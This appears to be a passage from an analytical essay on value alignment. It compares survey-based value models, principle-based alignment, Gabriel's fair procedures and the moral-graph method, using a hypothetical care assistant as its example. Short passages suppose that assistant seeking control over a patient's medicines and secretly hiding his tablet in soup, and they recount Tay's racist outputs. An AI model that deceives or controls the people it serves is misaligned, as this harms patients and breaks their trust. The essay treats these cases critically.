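Here *Nc* means that the conclusion is normative (a claim about what ought to happen), *Gc* means that the conclusion rests only on the premises, and *Np* means that at least one premise is also normative. *Gc* rules out valid inferences that add an ethical claim the premises don't support. For example, "few people tell the truth" implies "not everyone tells the truth, or deception is ethical", but it gives no support to the part about ethics.

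The developer can repair her argument by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that the added premise makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise for two reasons. People cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. People also don't want to share all the values they see in others, so machines built on this premise would have values that people themselves reject.

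The point about cheating is weaker against questionnaires than against systems that learn from behaviour, because few people would call cheating a guiding principle in their life. But this defence doesn't work for power, because people who value power do endorse it. Schwartz defines values as "desirable" goals, by which he means that somebody finds them desirable, and he leaves open whether they are.

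People's reasons for wanting power don't apply to a machine either. In the functional theory, promotion values such as power express survival needs, which a care assistant doesn't have. If it sought control over Tomasz's medicines and visitors, he would be worse off.

The developer could sensibly delete power from the assistant's target profile, but she would be relying on a moral judgement that no questionnaire contains. She needs a similar judgement for the values she keeps. For example, people tend to rate benevolence highly, but that isn't why a care assistant should be kind.

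### Copying people or starting from principles

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of alignment. Mimetic alignment copies what people do or say, including their preferences and survey answers. Anchored alignment bases a system's values on things worth valuing for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetically aligned machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, except in cases such as a gunman asking where your spouse is. Training a language model toward a country's average value profile is therefore mimetic alignment.

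Mimetic systems go wrong when the people they copy behave badly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, many of whom sent it racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft shut it down after it began to send similar messages. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians did better, keeping to the right as they did. But its designers had let it learn among considerate pedestrians, and it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street.

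Counting votes doesn't settle what an AI system ought to value. The Moral Machine website has collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. One research team built a system that gives each option points according to people's preferences and chooses the option with the most points. Kim and colleagues object that the most popular option can be wrong, as when Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837 voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

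They prefer principles that we can test by reasoning. Under one of these, generalisation, a plan passes only if someone's reasons for it would still hold if everybody with the same reasons did the same thing. Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, the shop would improve its security and he couldn't get away with it, so his plan fails the test.

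The same test could apply to the care assistant. Suppose it plans to hide the tablet in Tomasz's soup because he would be safer and wouldn't notice. If every care assistant did this, patients would start checking their soup, so the plan fails the test however highly people rate security.

Surveys are still useful, because whether a plan passes the test depends on facts about people. In some places, drivers push into traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. A plan to do this passes the test there but might fail elsewhere. Kim and colleagues call this combination of principles and facts about people "hybrid alignment".

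The result can also depend on how someone describes the reasons. An assistant that hides tablets only when a patient has advanced dementia and his family has agreed might pass. Someone has to decide which description is right and whether generalisation is the right test. The assistant's behaviour would still affect people who disagree with those decisions.

### A fair way to choose

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that we can't work out what AI should do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. He thinks the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair while they go on disagreeing about morality. He argues against trying to find the correct moral theory and program it into machines. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, so even someone who had found the correct theory couldn't convince everybody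 else, and building it into a powerful technology would force it on them.

Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI when people's moral beliefs differ. The first is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons. Human rights are a good candidate, because some people support them on religious grounds and others because they reduce harm. The second is to use John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want people to be able to control it. The third is to combine people's views through voting and discussion, although social choice theory shows that no voting rule meets every reasonable requirement.

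The veil of ignorance gives a reason to leave power out of the assistant's goals. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the patient, the nurse or the developer would have little reason to want an assistant that seeks control over patients. She could reach this conclusion even if she valued power in her own career.

Gabriel's approach isn't neutral between values, because it starts from the belief that people are free and equal. That belief fits with self-direction and universalism. Someone who puts tradition and conformity first might think that a father's opinion should count for more than his daughter's. Gabriel could reply that every procedure needs a starting assumption, and that accepting this one commits people to less than accepting a complete moral theory would.

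### A vocabulary without priorities

A defender of Schwartz or Gouveia can accept all of this and hold that the psychological models supply only a vocabulary, while ethics or a fair procedure supplies the priorities. When Tomasz refused his tablet, for example, Schwartz's theory provided names for the values at stake, but someone had to decide how much each one counted.

This reply deals well with power, because a map of values can include power without recommending it. An auditor needs a word for power even if she hopes not to find that value in a system, and a developer can tell a system to avoid power as easily as to pursue it.

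The models could also help with the procedure. If the health authority learns that patients care most about self-direction and their relatives about security, it knows which disagreement to ask them to discuss. Gabriel wants principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice, and researchers could use surveys to check whether they do.

A list of values with definitions would also improve on common practice in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. It also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, usually choices between two language model replies.

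The reply is right that describing a value doesn't mean recommending it. But vocabulary and priorities are harder to separate than it suggests.

### A list limits what people can ask for

Suppose the health authority asks patients to divide 100 points among Schwartz's ten values. Patients who care about something missing from the list, such as human oversight of the assistant, can't give it any points. The authority could add more values, but it would still be asking how much each one matters, and some demands can't be expressed that way.

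A patient who says, "Never lie to me about my medicines," is setting a limit, not asking for a large amount of honesty. Like the danger to Tomasz's life, that limit calls for a rule that overrides the total. Gabriel describes rights in this way, as claims that rule out certain treatment of a person and cannot easily be added up against other people's benefits.

A vocabulary of weighted goals therefore gives moral theories that weigh benefits an advantage over those that begin with rights. The authority can avoid this bias by settling patients' rights first and using the list only to choose among options that respect them. But it must then take part of its vocabulary from outside both psychological models.

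### One word, several meanings

People who endorse the same value can also disagree about what to do. The psychologist Gregory Maio, whose work Steinert discusses, argues that values are "abstract ideals that are best understood concretely". Two people may both endorse loyalty but understand it differently, or understand it the same way but disagree about how to achieve it.

Suppose Tomasz's nurse and his daughter both put benevolence first. The nurse thinks it means listening to him when he says the tablet makes him dizzy, while his daughter thinks it means getting him to take the tablet. They could give identical answers to the PVQ and still want the assistant to do opposite things.

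The same problem affects official principles for AI. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents interpreted these principles in substantially different ways, and Gabriel warns that words like "fairness" may be mere "placeholders". Some people think fairness means only that a system shouldn't be biased, while others think it also covers who gains and loses from the technology.

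Developers can reduce the ambiguity by attaching a concrete test to each value, as Osman and d'Inverno do. A test for benevolence would force the nurse and the daughter to discuss the tablet itself, and would show that agreeing to put benevolence first had settled very little.

### A person's values or a profession's?

Both psychological models start with individual motives, which may be the wrong source for some of the standards an assistant needs. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital. Nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and speak up for them, while doctors concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. The two professions also share principles of medical ethics. Averaging everyone's preferences could obscure both these principles and the differences between the professions.

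A nurse has to keep a patient's records confidential whether her own highest value is benevolence or achievement. That rule comes from her profession, and nobody could derive it by averaging nurses' value profiles.

Smart and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They think that values take their meaning from particular societies and situations, and that AI researchers have mostly ignored anthropology, which studies values in those settings. To see what researchers assume instead, they had two people read each of the 94 papers in their review and score it on a set of questions. The table shows some of their findings and how often the two readers agreed. A "thin" account treats values as quantities to calculate with, while a "thick" one describes their place in people's lives.

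| What the papers do | Share of papers | How often readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use preferences in place of values | 82% | 86% |
| Don't say whose values they mean | 91% | 80% |
| Give a thin account of values | 66% | 53% |
| Treat values as individual, not collective | Most | 61% |

The finding about individual values is one of the least reliable. Agreement on that question, corrected for chance, was only 0.03, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the figures they give for their 15 measures average 70%.

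The finding about preferences is more reliable, but the choice of papers made it likely. Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. A search that started from philosophy or psychology would probably have found fewer papers of this kind. Neither problem affects the example of confidentiality, which doesn't depend on how many researchers overlook it.

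### Is Schwartz's theory monistic?

Smart and colleagues also call the psychological theory of values, meaning mainly Schwartz's, "ultimately monistic". In philosophy, monism is the view that a single value, such as happiness, explains why everything else is valuable. Pluralists think several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves. Smart and colleagues call Schwartz's theory monistic because he ranks values by importance, which they think settles any conflict between values.

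Ranking values by importance isn't monism in the usual sense. A woman can put her daughter before her job without believing that both matter because of some third thing. Schwartz traces all ten values to three requirements of human life, but these explain why people have the values, not what makes the values good. He also allows two values to be equally important to someone, and then the ranking can't settle a conflict between them.

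Smart and colleagues also describe pluralism more loosely, as the view that value has several dimensions that we can't reduce to one. Their criticism has more force under this definition, because people rate wealth and social justice on the same scale in the SVS, and a designer can easily weight the ratings and add them up. But Schwartz's theory doesn't prescribe this, so the criticism applies better to some uses of it than to the theory itself.

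The criticism that Schwartz's theory is individualistic is partly right. His questionnaires, which AI researchers mostly use, ask people about themselves. But two of his three requirements concern cooperation and the survival of groups. Steinert also describes a separate account in which Schwartz treats cultural values as features of a society that exist outside individual minds. Researchers infer them from institutions, customs and shared beliefs. An AI researcher who wants collective values could therefore start with that account, although it wouldn't provide a profession's rules.

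### Values as what people pay attention to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) think that single words such as "freedom" and the broad motives that psychologists study are too vague to guide a language model. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they instead define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely a means to something else.

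Suppose you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend. You check that it is open and quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because closeness is part of what you care about in the friendship.

Klingefjord and colleagues call the things people attend to when making a choice "attentional policies". A policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. They write each value on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what to attend to.

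Honesty, for example, becomes several cards, including one about matching a claim to the strength of the evidence and another about noticing how someone might misunderstand your words. This addresses Maio's point. If Tomasz's nurse and daughter each made a card for benevolence, the cards would probably show their disagreement about the tablet.

#### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. It has four main steps:

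1. Each participant chooses one of three difficult questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider. If someone answers with a slogan, it asks what they paid attention to in a similar choice of their own, or what a person they admire would notice. It then writes a card, which the participant can edit.
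3. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of them and say whether the person became wiser. A value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, perhaps because it balances the old one with another concern.
4. If most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the wiser one and record the context in which it applies. Together, the arrows form a "moral graph".

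The researchers rank the values with PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed for web pages. An arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more than one from a value that nobody considers wise. In its usual form, a value's score is

0.15 + 0.85 × the sum of (score / number of outgoing arrows) for the values with arrows pointing to it.

Suppose participants judge value X wiser than three other values, and value Y wiser than X. The three values have no arrows pointing to them and score 0.15 each. X scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45, or 0.53, and Y scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53, or 0.60. Three arrows point to X and only one points to Y, but Y ranks higher because participants judged it wiser than X, which they judged wiser than the other three.

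#### What the trial found

The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Of the participants, 97% completed a card, and 89% felt that the process represented them well. After seeing their value's position in the graph, 89% thought it was fair. Participants also rated the process more highly than comparable samples rated a method in which people vote on short statements about how AI should behave.

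These results are good evidence that participants trusted the process, but weaker evidence that the graph identifies wise values. Each participant judged three stories, so the 100 arrows are based on an average of at most 15 judgements each. GPT-4 also wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results. They could test this by showing some participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction.

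They also report that values held by people with relevant experience rise to the top of the ranking. In the abortion scenario, GPT-4 identified 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion, and "Informed Autonomy" was their most common value. It climbed in the PageRank order as more participants' judgements were added, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers one value in one scenario, and only 22% of those conversations, about 13, produced that value.

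Participants chose cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). This may mean that the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them, but the software had selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, which made the ones from other scenarios more likely to seem relevant.

#### Does the graph supply the missing premise?

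The graph still records facts about people, namely which values a group of Americans considered wiser. To derive from it what an AI system should value, a developer must also assume that AI systems should follow the values people judge wisest. This assumption is more plausible than the assumption that AI systems should have whatever values people have, because participants can reject a value after thinking about it, even one they started with. It is also close to Gabriel's idea of a fair procedure.

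But a whole group can agree on a serious moral mistake. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the wisest choice for a person may also be the wrong one for a machine. A human therapist and an AI system, for example, might need different values in the same conversation. The method also doesn't resolve conflicts in which one side has to lose. For those, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest voting or separate models for different groups.

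Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial can't show how an assistant trained on it would behave. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adopts their account of values and extends the discussion to institutions such as markets and democratic government.

For the care assistant, the health authority could interview patients, relatives and nurses about refused medicines. The cards from these interviews would give the developer far more guidance than a score for benevolence. The authority would still have to justify whom it interviewed, and decide what the assistant must never do even if most participants would allow it.
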